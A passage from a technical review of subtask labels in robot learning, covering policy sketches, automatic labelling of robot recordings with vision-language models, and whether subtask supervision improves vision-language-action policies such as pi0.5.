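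Protopapa and colleagues give no numerical score for the boundaries. The simulator also supplied the class and exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to get from a detector. GORDON doesn't need subtask labels, but it does need good object recognition, and its segments, like OMPN's, have no names.

### The best policy that a list allows

A human's list can be correct and still limit the agent's performance. In the maze from the sketch experiments, the listed directions always lead to the goal room, but a shorter route may exist. Suppose the listed route takes 20 steps and the shortest takes 12. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is 0.12 for the listed route and 0.28 for the shortest. The agent could take the shorter route only if its subpolicy for "right" sometimes went in another direction, which would hurt performance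 on the other tasks that use that subpolicy.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines a *hierarchically optimal* policy as one that earns the most reward of all the policies consistent with the given structure. More training can bring an agent closer to this policy but not past it. If the structure set by the human's list excludes the best policy, the agent will always earn less reward than that policy would.

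An agent that learns each subtask separately may not do even that well, like the office agent that fetched coffee from the nearest machine even when this made the whole trip longer. In Dietterich's example, a robot loses one point per move and must get from the left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand one. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. The subtask "exit" rewards both doors equally, so a robot three moves from the lower door and four from the upper takes the lower and needs nine moves in total instead of six. Dietterich calls such a policy *recursively optimal* because each part is the best it can be given the parts below it, even though the policy as a whole is not.

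A designer could fix this by setting the pseudo-reward to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower, but would have to know these values before the agent had learned anything. Even so, training the subtasks separately lets the agent solve each one without considering where it will be used, which makes the subtasks easier to share.

Mistakes in the termination predicate can do more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot completes the subtask sooner by going back into the left-hand room. It then exits that room again and repeats the loop forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in complex domains.

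### Where one subtask hands over to the next

Each subpolicy works only from certain starting states. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's *success region* as the states from which it succeeds with at least a chosen probability. A sequence is reliable only if each subpolicy ends inside the success region of the next. For example, a robot might put a block in a drawer and leave its gripper inside, when its "close drawer" subpolicy has only ever started with the gripper outside. Both subtasks would seem fine when checked separately, but the whole task would fail.

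Jiang and colleagues address this by overlapping the training segments, so that each subpolicy also learns from the end of the subtask before it and the beginning of the one after. They also train several policies for each skill under different assumptions, for example that a grasp depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object. Each policy comes with notes on its assumptions, expected starting states and test results. A language-model agent reads these notes to choose which policy to run.

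They tested this on 16 simulated tasks that skipped or reordered skills, or started a skill in conditions absent from the demonstrations. The full system solved 8. With the notes hidden, the same policies solved 2, and a fixed rule that followed the demonstrated order solved 1. The rule also cycled through the policies for each skill regardless of the situation, so we can't tell how much of its poor result came from the fixed order alone. Many of the remaining failures followed a dropped object, a drawer pushed shut, or a skill started outside its trained conditions, and the demonstrations contained no examples of recovery.

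### How errors multiply

If each subtask succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, $n$ subtasks all succeed with probability $p^n$. With a 95 per cent success rate on each subtask, an agent completes all of four subtasks 81 per cent of the time and all of ten only 60 per cent of the time. To complete all ten 95 per cent of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.5 per cent on each.

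Real failures are seldom independent. Hand-overs between subtasks make the overall success rate lower than the formula predicts, because people usually measure $p$ from good starting states. When Protopapa and colleagues tested the three shoe-box subtasks separately, the success rates were 98.8, 98.8 and 95.0 per cent, which predict 93 per cent for the full sequence. It succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time, even though each subpolicy had trained from varied starting states and a motion planner moved the arm into position between subtasks. The results varied by 12 points between training runs, so part of this gap may be due to chance.

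Failures can also cluster in the same training runs, which makes the formula too pessimistic. On the task of taking shoes out of a box, three of the five training runs with hand-written rewards always completed the first two stages, and the other two never completed the first.

Letting the agent retry raises the success rate more than a modest improvement in skill does. If an agent that completes each subtask 95 per cent of the time can notice a failure and try once more from an equally good state, its success rate per subtask rises to 99.75 per cent, and it completes all ten subtasks in a sequence about 98 per cent of the time. With a fixed sketch, a retry is possible only if the subpolicy tries again before it chooses STOP. The agent can also choose actions that take later subtasks into account. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) does this by estimating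 and maximising the probability that the whole sequence succeeds.

### Lists with mistakes in them

There seem to be no published experiments that train a sketch-guided agent on sketches with wrong, missing or reordered names. This is a serious gap, because people who write hundreds of sketches will make mistakes. The missing-skill test by Rivera and colleagues comes closest, but it removed a skill from a library and used no sketch. A list can also be too coarse, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where the hybrid agent struggled with the last subtask.

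*Action-Sketcher* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from robot manipulation. Its "sketches" are marks on a camera image, such as boxes and key points, together with an instruction for the current subtask. Training on human-curated annotations raised success by 7.6 percentage points more than training on automatic ones, mainly because fewer sketches were inaccurate. The automatic annotations still helped, so this kind of supervision can work despite some errors.

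Policy sketches may tolerate fewer mistakes in the human's list. Suppose someone labels the planks task "get wood, use workbench", which is already the sketch for sticks. The subpolicies get no information that distinguishes the two tasks, so the agent behaves the same way in both and fails at one of them unless it learns to make both products every time. The curriculum adds longer tasks only after the agent succeeds at every short one, so one wrong subtask name could keep the agent from ever attempting a bridge or a gem.

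## Can ordinary language, or another model, supply the subtask labels?

A sketch-guided agent can use only the subtask names somebody has given it, and that person has to use them consistently. This is manageable with the eight names in the crafting game, but a household robot would need far more, since ten verbs and a hundred objects already make a thousand possible names. The agent also treats each name as a separate symbol, so it can't tell that "pick up the egg" and "pick up the ladle" share a verb. Descriptions in ordinary English should help, because a network that processes the words can apply what it has learned about "pick up" to an object it has rarely handled.

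### Describing a tenth of the demonstrations

Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2022), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, trained an agent on about 21,000 demonstrations of household tasks, only 2,000 of which had subtask descriptions. These descriptions were ordered lists of English phrases, such as "Find a knife", without marked boundaries between subtasks in the demonstration, much like a policy sketch. The other 19,000 demonstrations came with only a goal, such as "Slice and chill a tomato".

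The agent has two parts, both built on T5-small, a small pretrained language model. The meta-controller turns the goal into a list of subtask descriptions, and a single subpolicy carries out each description until it chooses STOP. The meta-controller doesn't use the camera images, so its plan is in effect a sketch that the agent generates itself and can't revise as it acts.

For a goal $g$, the method scores a way of dividing and describing a demonstration by

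$$\prod_{k}\;\pi^C(\tau_k\mid \tau_{<k},g)\;\Big[\prod_{i\in \text{segment }k}\pi^E(a_i\mid\tau_k,\dots)\Big]\;\pi^E(\text{STOP}\mid\tau_k,\dots)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th description, $\pi^C$ is the meta-controller and $\pi^E$ is the subpolicy. The score is high if the meta-controller would plausibly write these descriptions for this goal, and the subpolicy would plausibly respond to each one with the recorded actions and then stop. Training, which Sharma and colleagues call (SL)³, raises this score in a loop:

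1. The subpolicy is useless at first, so a simple statistical model with three hidden states cuts every demonstration where the pattern of actions changes. These first cuts assign 87.9 per cent of actions to the right segment.
2. A labelling network, trained on the 2,000 described demonstrations, proposes a description for each segment of the others. It uses the goal, the actions in the segment and the actions in the next one.
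3. The meta-controller, the subpolicy and the labelling network train on all the demonstrations, with the original and the proposed descriptions.
4. A program finds the best-scoring boundaries for every demonstration under the updated networks, and the loop returns to step 2.

The descriptions that came with the 2,000 demonstrations never change. Like TACO, the method uses the subpolicy to help find the boundaries, but it keeps only the best alignment in each round, whereas TACO sums over all of them. It also has to infer any missing descriptions, whereas TACO gets them from the sketch.

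Guessing the labels is easier here than it would be on a real robot. The method writes each recorded action as a short command that already names the object, such as "put the cup on the table", so it is easy to infer a label like "Heat the potato" from a few commands. A robot arm's recording contains joint angles, and a labeller would have to identify the potato from the images.

### What a tenth of the descriptions was enough for

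The benchmark, ALFRED, has 120 simulated household rooms. At test time the agents received only the goal. The table shows how many subtasks they completed.

| Agent | Demonstrations with descriptions | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| (SL)³ | 10% | 50% |
| (SL)³ | All | 53% |
| Two-level policy that does not infer boundaries | All | 39% |
| Single policy from goal to actions | None used | 25% |

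Ten times as many descriptions added only three points. But (SL)³ by itself completed no whole tasks, and neither did the other two agents. Its weakness was navigation, and it succeeded on only 13 per cent of "go to" subtasks. The demonstrator always had information about where everything was, so the recordings contain no searching to imitate. The paper's claim to match state-of-the-art systems depends on a navigation module borrowed from a rival system called HLSM. When Sharma and colleagues used that module for the "Find" subtasks, the agent completed 15.5 per cent of tasks, close to the 17.2 per cent they measured for HLSM itself. With a planner that had the true layout of the house, it completed 40.4 per cent.

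Sharma and colleagues also replaced the navigation descriptions with phrases such as "Find the apple". ALFRED's annotators had written directions to turn right at the fridge and take a few steps, which no planner could produce for a house it has never seen. The name of the object came from a formal plan that ALFRED stores with each demonstration, so someone with only recordings and the annotators' English would have had to identify the object another way.

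A second test measures the percentage of subtasks for which the agent predicts exactly the demonstrated actions, ignoring which object it selects. Training on the 2,000 described demonstrations alone gave 52 per cent. Inferring descriptions for the other 19,000 raised this to 56, and using all the real descriptions raised it to 58. Without T5's earlier training on text, the version with 10 per cent of the descriptions dropped to 49. Supplying the true boundaries produced the largest gain, to 65 per cent. Missing descriptions therefore did less harm than misplaced boundaries, and a small sample of descriptions plus a pretrained model supplied most of what the agent needed from language.

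The benefit also depends on long demonstrations. When Sharma and colleagues replaced all navigation with a single "teleport" action, the average demonstration shrank from 50 actions to 9, and the three methods scored within about three points of one another.

Unlike a fixed list of symbols, English lets the agent write plans for goals outside its training. In the training data, objects were heated only after slicing, but the agent put the steps in the right order when asked to slice a heated apple. For a task with a carrot, it began with "Find the lettuce" and then continued correctly with the carrot. When asked to clean a bowl and then slice it, the agent planned to slice the bowl. These tests covered only the written plans, and Sharma and colleagues say that carrying out the plans would take further work.

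### Boundaries from an ordered list of names

By 2026, vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, had taken over much of the work of describing subtasks. In the robot system *Cortex*, one such model chooses the subtask and a second model carries it out by turning images and instructions into motor commands. Qwen3-VL-235B relabelled the subtasks in public recordings to provide training data for Cortex. The automatically labelled video totals more than 4,000 hours.

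For the project's own robot recordings, *Cortex* assumes that the ordered subtask names are available, for instance from the task instruction or a program. Qwen-VL proposes rough boundaries for some reference recordings. Dynamic programming of the kind used for sketches and transcripts finds the boundaries in the rest. This matching uses the robot's state and actions and simple image features, but not the text.

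Each subtask $k$ has a typical frame, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The cost of assigning frame $x_t$ to that subtask is

$$c_k(t)=(x_t-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(x_t-\mu_k)+\log|\Sigma_k|$$

which grows as the frame looks less like the subtask. The program averages this over a candidate segment from frame $i$ to frame $j$ to get $E_k(i,j)$. It then adds a penalty for unusual length,

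$$P_k(i,j)=\lambda_d\Big(\frac{j-i}{T}-\rho_k\Big)^2$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of the recording that the subtask should take. If picking up a beaker normally takes a quarter of a 400-frame recording, a segment of 100 frames incurs no penalty and one of 180 frames incurs $0.04\lambda_d$. A third term, $M(j)$, penalises boundaries where the arm is moving fast, because robots tend to slow down between subtasks. The lowest total cost of ending subtask $k$ at frame $j$ is then

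$$D_k(j)=\min_{i<j}\big[D_{k-1}(i)+E_k(i,j)+P_k(i,j)+M(j)\big]$$

The last subtask has to end with the recording. Tracing the minima backwards gives the boundaries.

*Cortex* calls this "annotation-free", meaning that nobody marks boundaries by hand, but someone or something still has to provide the right subtask names in the right order. The method also fixes the boundaries before training the low-level policy on them, an approach that produced poor subpolicies when Shiarlis and colleagues tried it with CTC. The extra cues from duration and motion may make up for this, but *Cortex* illustrates its boundaries with example recordings and does not appear to score them against hand-marked ones. For some demonstrations of the harder tasks, people calibrated the boundaries by hand, particularly around grasping, pouring, placing and letting go of tools.

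People supply the labels differently in simulation. A programmer puts each group of commands in the demonstration script inside a named block, such as "pick up the cola". The subtask starts when the program enters the block and ends when it leaves, so the boundaries are exact and the programmer chooses them all.

### Labelling 20,000 hours

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PDRVLA*, label robot recordings from many public collections without needing an ordered list for each task. Where a collection already has subtask labels, they keep them. For the rest, Qwen3.8-27B writes the descriptions and finds the boundaries as follows:

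1. It receives one frame per second, or more for short recordings, in windows of up to 128 frames. Neighbouring windows overlap by 16 frames.
2. For each window it lists the subtasks and where they begin and end.
3. Where two windows overlap, a program takes each frame's label from the window whose midpoint is nearer.
4. The program joins the windows and copies each label to all the frames in between. Frames after the last boundary get the label "done".

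Subtask labels of both kinds cover about 1.88 million episodes, 1.79 billion frames and 20,101 hours. A person labelling the recordings as fast as they play would need about ten years of full-time work. The model processed 78 million sampled frames, 4.4 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues also turned some of the labels into 1.1 million questions about the current, next or remaining subtasks, and 17 per cent of the questions rely on labels that came with the source data.

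Sparse sampling limits how exact the boundaries can be. At one frame per second, the images show the gripper open in one frame and closed in the next, but not the moment it closes. The recordings have roughly 25 frames per second, so a boundary can be about two dozen frames off even if the model interprets every image correctly. This error hardly matters for answering what the robot is doing now, but it matters more for training a policy to stop at the right moment. The main text of *PDRVLA* describes careful filtering of corrupted recordings but no audit of the subtask labels.

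### Labels left over from making the data

*SADP* (Hu and Horii, 2026) avoids labelling finished recordings by keeping the steps that generated them. GPT-4o breaks an instruction into short steps and writes a motion plan for each, a motion planner carries them out in order, and the recording becomes a demonstration. Earlier work with such systems usually discarded the steps afterwards and trained a policy on the whole task. In *SADP*, each segment consists of the frames recorded while the planner was executing one step. The policy learns when to move on by training on each segment's last frame, which works much like a STOP action.

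These boundaries record exactly when the planner finished each step, but not whether the step worked. GPT-4o provides the only check, by judging from the final image whether the whole task succeeded. The system needed between 30 and 129 attempts per task to get 30 accepted demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, 381 attempts in all. Opening a drawer had the lowest acceptance rate, at 23 per cent. Failed attempts matter little in simulation, but on a physical robot somebody has to reset the scene.

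Hu and Horii tested the trained switch on 30 new demonstrations per task from the same generator. It switched at exactly the generator's boundary in 79.4 per cent of segments, early in 4.0 per cent, and had not switched by the end of the segment in 16.6 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the system that produced the training labels, so reproducing the generator's errors would count as correct. In a more informative test, a human operator decided when each step was complete, and the policy's average success rate rose from 79.2 to 84.4 per cent. The gain was largest, about 12 percentage points, on a pushing task where the automatic switch was often wrong.

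In the same experiments, Hu and Horii replaced each description with its position in the list, such as "step 3". Average success fell to 64.4 per cent, and success on the pushing task fell from 75.0 to 41.7 per cent. That task repeats the same push several times, and numbering gives each repetition a different label, while a description lets them share one. A symbol used consistently for every push, as in a policy sketch, would presumably also let them share a label, so the result is stronger evidence for consistent names than for English.

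### How often the machine labels are wrong

The largest human check of automatic subtask labels, reported in *ProcVLM* (2026), covered 92,465 recordings. A recording passed only if every description was right and every boundary lay within one second of the event in the video. About half passed. The pass rate was 77 per cent for recordings from OXE, a large pooled collection, and 33 per cent for those from DROID, which people gathered in many real-world settings.

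A single mistake fails a whole recording, so the individual labels are better than these figures suggest. If every recording had five subtasks and errors were independent, a 33 per cent pass rate would mean that about 80 per cent of subtasks had a correct description and boundary, and a 77 per cent pass rate would mean about 95 per cent. The reviewers traced many of the failures in DROID to missing or vague task instructions. Without a clear instruction, a model has to infer the purpose of each movement. In another collection, with longer recordings, segmentation errors accumulated. *ProcVLM* still treats the rejected recordings as useful for pretraining, since a recording with one late boundary contains plenty of correct labels.

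Other projects do less checking or check something different. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 three times on identical inputs from five recordings. All three answers matched in 87.4 per cent of cases, and all three differed in 2.3 per cent. This measures how consistent the labels are, but not whether they are correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake three times. In *CycleVLA* (2026), five people corrected boundaries that a language model had inferred from a text summary of the robot's movements. The difficult tasks were those with a lot of rotation and no clear opening or closing of the gripper, where a movement summary is least useful.

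*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to propose the subtasks, refine their boundaries and verify the result. Labels that fail get one automatic revision, and people review what remains unresolved. These checks should catch slips such as overlapping segments, but they are less likely to catch a misreading of the scene, because the same model may repeat it when verifying its own work. *RoboARCade* (2026) gives some reason for caution about machine judges. It tests models that control a robot live, and when these models ended an episode as complete or moved on from a subtask, they were right in 27.7 to 64.0 per cent of cases. Labelling is an easier job, since a labeller can also look at what happened next.

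Rules can replace some of this judgement. *SSC* (2026) argues that free-form descriptions are hard to check automatically because people and models can phrase the same thing in many ways, while rigid forms with many narrow fields are often left partly empty. It stores each subtask in a structured form and checks the sequence for consistency. For instance, the robot must pick up an object before releasing it, the object must stay the same in between, and the gripper must open or close at about the stated time. These checks would catch labels that have the robot putting down a cup it never picked up, but they would miss labels that are consistent and name the wrong cup.

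### What people still decide

Several newer systems have brought back the fixed vocabulary that open-ended language was supposed to remove. *Cortex* allows 32 skills, each with a strict template, and converts "grasp the beaker" into "pick up the beaker" before the low-level policy receives it. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), a fully automatic pipeline chooses from 18 kinds of action, although it can name any object. *ActMem* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL a closed list of phrases for its real-robot tasks, discards anything outside the list, and has people spot-check the results. The low-level policy needs consistent wording, as the crafting agent did, and a designer still has to choose the words.

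Some projects rely more on human annotators. In *SuperSuit* (2026), a model proposes boundaries, and annotators then correct the labels in a video interface. Annotators for *Beyond Linear Decodability* marked every boundary by hand and used a separate vocabulary for each task.

Somebody also has to decide how large a subtask is. Suppose a robot puts a piece of bread on a plate. *Innata-0* (2026) counts reaching for, grasping and lifting the bread as one subtask, and placing and releasing it as another. If the robot misses twice before it grasps the bread, all three attempts belong to the first subtask. *From Foundation to Application* treats grasping, carrying and releasing as a single subtask, and starts a new one only when the object or the type of action changes or the robot pauses for a while. An accuracy score can't show which division is better, because the same labels would be correct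 under one set of rules and wrong under the other.

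## Do subtask labels improve large pretrained robot policies?

Many of these labelled recordings go towards training *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start from a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations. Each training example pairs an observation $o_t$ and an instruction $\ell$ with a short run of recorded actions, called an *action chunk*. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

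$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

This is behavioural cloning with an instruction as an extra input. The instruction usually names the whole task, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and the network has to infer the subtasks. Pretraining may already have captured a lot about how people wash dishes, so it isn't obvious that subtask labels would add much.

### Naming the subtask before acting

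Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. Given "clean the bedroom" and the current camera images, the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up pillow". It then produces a chunk of 50 actions to carry out that subtask, which is about one second of movement. A single network does both jobs, so it is its own meta-controller and its own subpolicy:

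$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat\ell\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the overall instruction and $\hat\ell$ is the subtask. The factor that produces the actions doesn't contain $\ell$, so the arm's movements depend on "pick up pillow" and the images but not on the request to clean the bedroom. The crafting agent's subpolicies had no access to the overall task either. Unlike them, π0.5 has no STOP action. A subtask ends when the model chooses again and writes a different phrase.

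Annotators added subtask labels to all the robot recordings that involved several subtasks. Expert users also guided a trained robot through household tasks by giving it one subtask command after another, while the learned low-level policy controlled its movements. These *verbal instructions* resemble the high-level labels of Le and colleagues, because they name a good subtask in states the robot reached through its own behaviour. They make up only about 11 per cent of the high-level examples for mobile robots.

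Most of the other training data had little to do with tidying homes. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as robots fixed to tables and captioned images from the web.

### Taking the labels away

Black and colleagues compared seven versions of a robot policy, six that chose subtasks in different ways and one that used none. The robots worked in mock homes that were not in the training data, where they had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Each version had about 40 trials, ten per task, and earned points for partial progress. In the drawer task, for example, the robot got one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.

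| Version | Subtask labels in training | Who names the subtask at run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Yes | The model | Best |
| Implicit | Yes | Nobody | Runner-up |
| No labels | No | Nobody | Significantly worse |
| No verbal instructions | Yes, apart from these | The model | Significantly worse |
| No web data | Yes | The model | Significantly worse |
| Human expert | Yes | A person | Below the full model |
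| GPT-4 | Yes, for the low-level policy | GPT-4, with a list of common labels | Worst |

Neither the implicit version nor the one without labels outputs a subtask when it runs, so the performance gap between them measures what the labels contribute during training. The gap between the full model and the implicit version measures the benefit of generating the subtask before acting. Black and colleagues conclude that training on subtask prediction alone provides a significant part of the benefit. A plausible reason is that a network can't predict "pick up the plate" without representing which plates are still on the counter, and it can use the same internal features to choose its actions.

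Labels may therefore help more as a training signal than as commands. But the ranking suggests that a badly chosen command is worse than none. The versions without verbal instructions, without web data and with GPT-4 all issued commands to the same kind of low-level policy, and all did worse than the implicit version, which issued none. Removing the verbal instructions led to this result even though they were a small share of the data. They were the only labels that people gave while watching what the trained policy could and could not do.

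GPT-4 chose from the labels that the robot's training data used most often, so unfamiliar wording was probably not its main problem. It had no training on robot data and dates from 2023, so a current model might do better. The full model's lead over the human expert is harder to explain. Black and colleagues suggest that the full model learns strategies that help its own low-level policy succeed, which a person might not discover. With 40 trials per version, a small lead could also be due to chance.

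### Gains too small to establish

Wang and colleagues, who labelled 20,000 hours of recordings by machine, trained their own VLA on them and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks that varies the lighting, camera position and wording of the instruction, among other things. The same trained model succeeded 89.93 per cent of the time with the instruction alone and 90.23 per cent when they added its own predicted subtask.

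The gain of 0.3 points is about 30 more successes in 10,030 cases. It could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points if the two runs were independent. There was a gain of about one point in cases where the camera or the robot's starting position had changed, and a loss of less than one point in cases where the lighting, background or wording had changed.

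This result doesn't contradict the π0.5 results. Wang and colleagues' model had trained on questions about subtasks in both conditions, so their comparison is like the one between the full π0.5 and the implicit version. Their comparison measures only the value of naming the subtask at run time, on tasks where the model already succeeded nine times in ten.

They also tested longer descriptions, which cover the scene, the progress so far and the next motion. This style of text goes by the name *embodied chain of thought*. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a different training setup from the previous test:

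| Setting | LIBERO, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on descriptions | 92.8 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| Trained on descriptions, none written at run time | 96.0 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Trained on descriptions and writes them at run time | 95.6 | 68.7 | 79.1 |

As in π0.5, training on the text helped even when the model wrote none at run time, at least on long tasks. That gain disappears when all the LIBERO-Plus tasks are counted. Writing the text at run time brought no further gain, although it did in π0.5.

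*SuperSuit* tested subtask labels as a training signal on a real robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Its researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 110 demonstrations, 100 of which a person had recorded in a wearable exoskeleton with no robot present. One version learned only the actions. The other also learned to predict the current subtask, using labels that a person had checked. The figures are successes in 20 trials:

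| Task | Actions only | Actions and subtask labels |
|---|---|---|
| Put a tripod and a connector in a box | 17 | 17 |
| Collect scattered blocks | 12 | 13 |
| Stack crates | 8 | 10 |

*SuperSuit* describes the benefit as "unestablished", which is fair. Each version was trained only once, and the table shows the best of three saved checkpoints. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 40 to 50 per cent would require nearly 400 trials of each version. There is also reason to expect a small effect, because both versions started from π0.5, which had already learned from Physical Intelligence's subtask labels. The experiment therefore measures what a few more labels add, not how a policy would perform without any.

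### When an old command misleads the robot

Subtask commands had a much larger effect when Wang and colleagues used harder tasks. They chose eight from RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and ran 100 episodes of each. The baseline was a separately trained policy that received only the overall instruction. The other policy also received its own predicted subtask, which it updated after every 1, 8 or 32 action chunks of eight motor commands each.

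| How often the policy updates the subtask | Average success | Updates that changed the subtask |
|---|---|---|
| No subtask (baseline) | 26.25% | – |
| Every chunk | 32.25% | 11.6% |
| Every 8 chunks | 32.13% | 26.5% |
| Every 32 chunks | 20.63% | 56.1% |

With frequent updates, success was six points above the baseline. Over 800 episodes, this difference is unlikely to be sampling noise alone, but the two policies came from different training runs and could differ for other reasons.

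The last three rows all use the same trained policy, so the fall from 32 to 21 per cent must come from how old the command was. When the policy kept each subtask for 32 chunks, more than half of the updates changed the subtask, so the robot must often have been trying to follow a command it had already completed. On a task that involves selecting a cutting tool, success fell from 60 to 33 per cent. *RMBench* also attributes a large loss of success to mistimed switches.

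Updating every 8 chunks worked as well on average as updating every chunk, which may be the useful result for a designer. Most of the predictions made after every chunk repeated the previous one, so the robot could skip them and save computation. The effect varied by task, however. Less frequent updates lowered success from 60 to 50 per cent on the tool task and raised it from 15 to 22 per cent on the ArrangeTea task.

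### Stages and keyframes from the gripper

Subtask supervision doesn't have to use names. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision*, get two kinds of labels from the record of when the robot's grippers opened and closed:

- The *stage* label is "skill" while any gripper is closed and for 25 frames (about a second) on either side. Otherwise it is "motion".
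- The *keyframe* label is the set of joint positions that the robot will have when a gripper next opens or closes. After the last such event, it is the robot's final position.

Suppose a gripper closes on a mug at frame 100 and opens at frame 180. Frames 75 to 205 are labeled "skill". The keyframe target is the joint positions at the grasp for every frame up to 100, the joint positions at the release for frames 101 to 180, and the robot's final position for any later frames.

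During training, two small extra networks predict these labels from the VLA's internal features, and their errors count a little towards the total loss:

$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+0.01\,L_{\text{stage}}+0.01\,L_{\text{keyframe}}$$

The robot doesn't use either prediction when it runs, so any improvement must come from what the policy learned. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with and without the extra losses on ten simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. With the losses, average success rose from 52.4 to 59.8 per cent, and every task improved. On a real arm, the average over four tasks rose from 40.0 to 62.5 per cent, or from 16 to 25 successes in 40 trials.

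They then removed or changed parts of the method on four of the simulated tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without the extra labels | 47.8% |
| Stage and keyframe labels | 58.5% |
| Keyframe labels only | 53.3% |
| Stage labels only | 54.3% |
| Keyframe target replaced by the position 50 steps ahead | 50.0% |

The paper's text swaps 53.3 and 54.3, but the scores for individual tasks average to the figures shown here. Either way, each kind of label provides roughly half of the gain. The last row controls for the possibility that an extra prediction task helps simply by giving the network more to learn from. Predicting a target at an arbitrary future moment left the policy only about two points above the baseline, so the moments when the gripper opens or closes seem to matter.

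Xu and colleagues say that the labels help more on tasks with more gripper changes. The real-robot results fit this claim, with gains as low as 10 points on the simpler tasks and as high as 30 on longer ones, but each task had only ten trials. The simulated results don't fit it, since the average gain was 7.5 points on the six tasks with two keyframes and 7.25 on the four longer ones.

These labels require no annotators and no subtask vocabulary, but they depend on the gripper opening and closing during the task. Pushing a box or wiping a table with a closed gripper would produce no useful boundaries.

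### Commands that show where to act

"Pick up the cup" is ambiguous when there are three cups on the table. *Action-Sketcher* removes the ambiguity by drawing a sketch on the camera image. A box marks the object, a point shows where to touch or aim, and an arrow shows the intended movement. The model draws a new sketch when it predicts that a subtask has ended or something has gone wrong, and otherwise keeps acting on the current one.

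*Action-Sketcher* stacked blocks in simulation in 34.5 per cent of attempts with its sketches and 9.8 per cent without them. On a real table-tidying task, removing the sketches reduced the share of subtasks it completed from 52.0 to 15.0 per cent. These drops probably overstate what sketches would add to an ordinary policy. π0.5 completed 31.2 per cent of the subtasks on the same table, about twice as many as *Action-Sketcher* without its sketches, so the system seems to depend heavily on sketches once it has trained with them. With sketches, it still outperformed π0.5 by 27 percentage points on the blocks and 21 on the table, but the two models also differ in their training data.

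On the standard LIBERO tasks, the sketches barely changed the average score. *Action-Sketcher* scored 96.9 per cent and π0.5 scored 96.8, which leaves little room for improvement. The gap was larger on the long LIBERO tasks, where *Action-Sketcher* scored 96.0 and π0.5 scored 92.4.

About 61 per cent of its failures came from inaccurate sketches. When a person could pause the robot and correct the sketch before it moved, the share of subtasks completed rose by 16 to 23 percentage points on three real tasks. The share for pouring tea still reached only 44 per cent, so weak low-level skill probably still limited the robot, as in *Yell At Your Robot*.

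### Longer descriptions of each segment

*How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes only the text paired with them. A vision-language model writes four descriptions of each segment, covering the movement, the scene layout, the arm's pose, and the segment's purpose within the task. For "open the drawer", the movement description might mention reaching for the handle and pulling, while the scene description would give the drawer's location and what is near it.

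Kim and colleagues trained policies on each kind of description and found that none was best for every task, so they trained a small model, the *instructor*, to look at the scene once and write the kind of description that suits the task. The robot starts with the ordinary instruction and receives the description at the first chunk boundary after the instructor finishes writing it, so it never has to wait. On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, a policy built on π0.5 succeeded 5 percentage points more often with the instructor than a policy trained on the short task labels alone.

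This came within 3 points of an oracle that used the best kind of description for each task. The oracle's score is probably slightly inflated, because Kim and colleagues picked the best kind after seeing the results, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

Human annotators don't have to write the descriptions, but training the instructor requires a record of which kind works. Kim and colleagues made this record by running the policy with all four kinds on each training task and measuring its success. When every kind did worse than the short label, they trained the instructor to write nothing. So more language does not always help, and finding out where it does requires a success test for each task. These tests are easy to run in a simulator but could be a lot of work on a real robot.

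### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can also learn to disregard its instructions. Suppose that every training recording with a mug beside an open drawer shows the robot putting the mug in the drawer. The images then determine the task, and

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=\pi(a\mid o)$$

holds for every example in the data. A policy that ignores $\ell$ can reach the same training loss as one that uses it, so training gives the network no reason to connect the words with the actions. The same can happen with subtasks. If the next subtask is always obvious from the scene, its label contains no new information at that moment.

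An instruction-swap experiment tests whether a policy uses its instruction by changing the words while keeping the scene the same. In such experiments from 2026, a policy ignored the instruction when the scene already predicted the task. Ordinary success rates can't reveal this, because the policy does the right thing as long as the instruction matches the scene. A subtask label could therefore be accurate and still have no effect on what the robot does.

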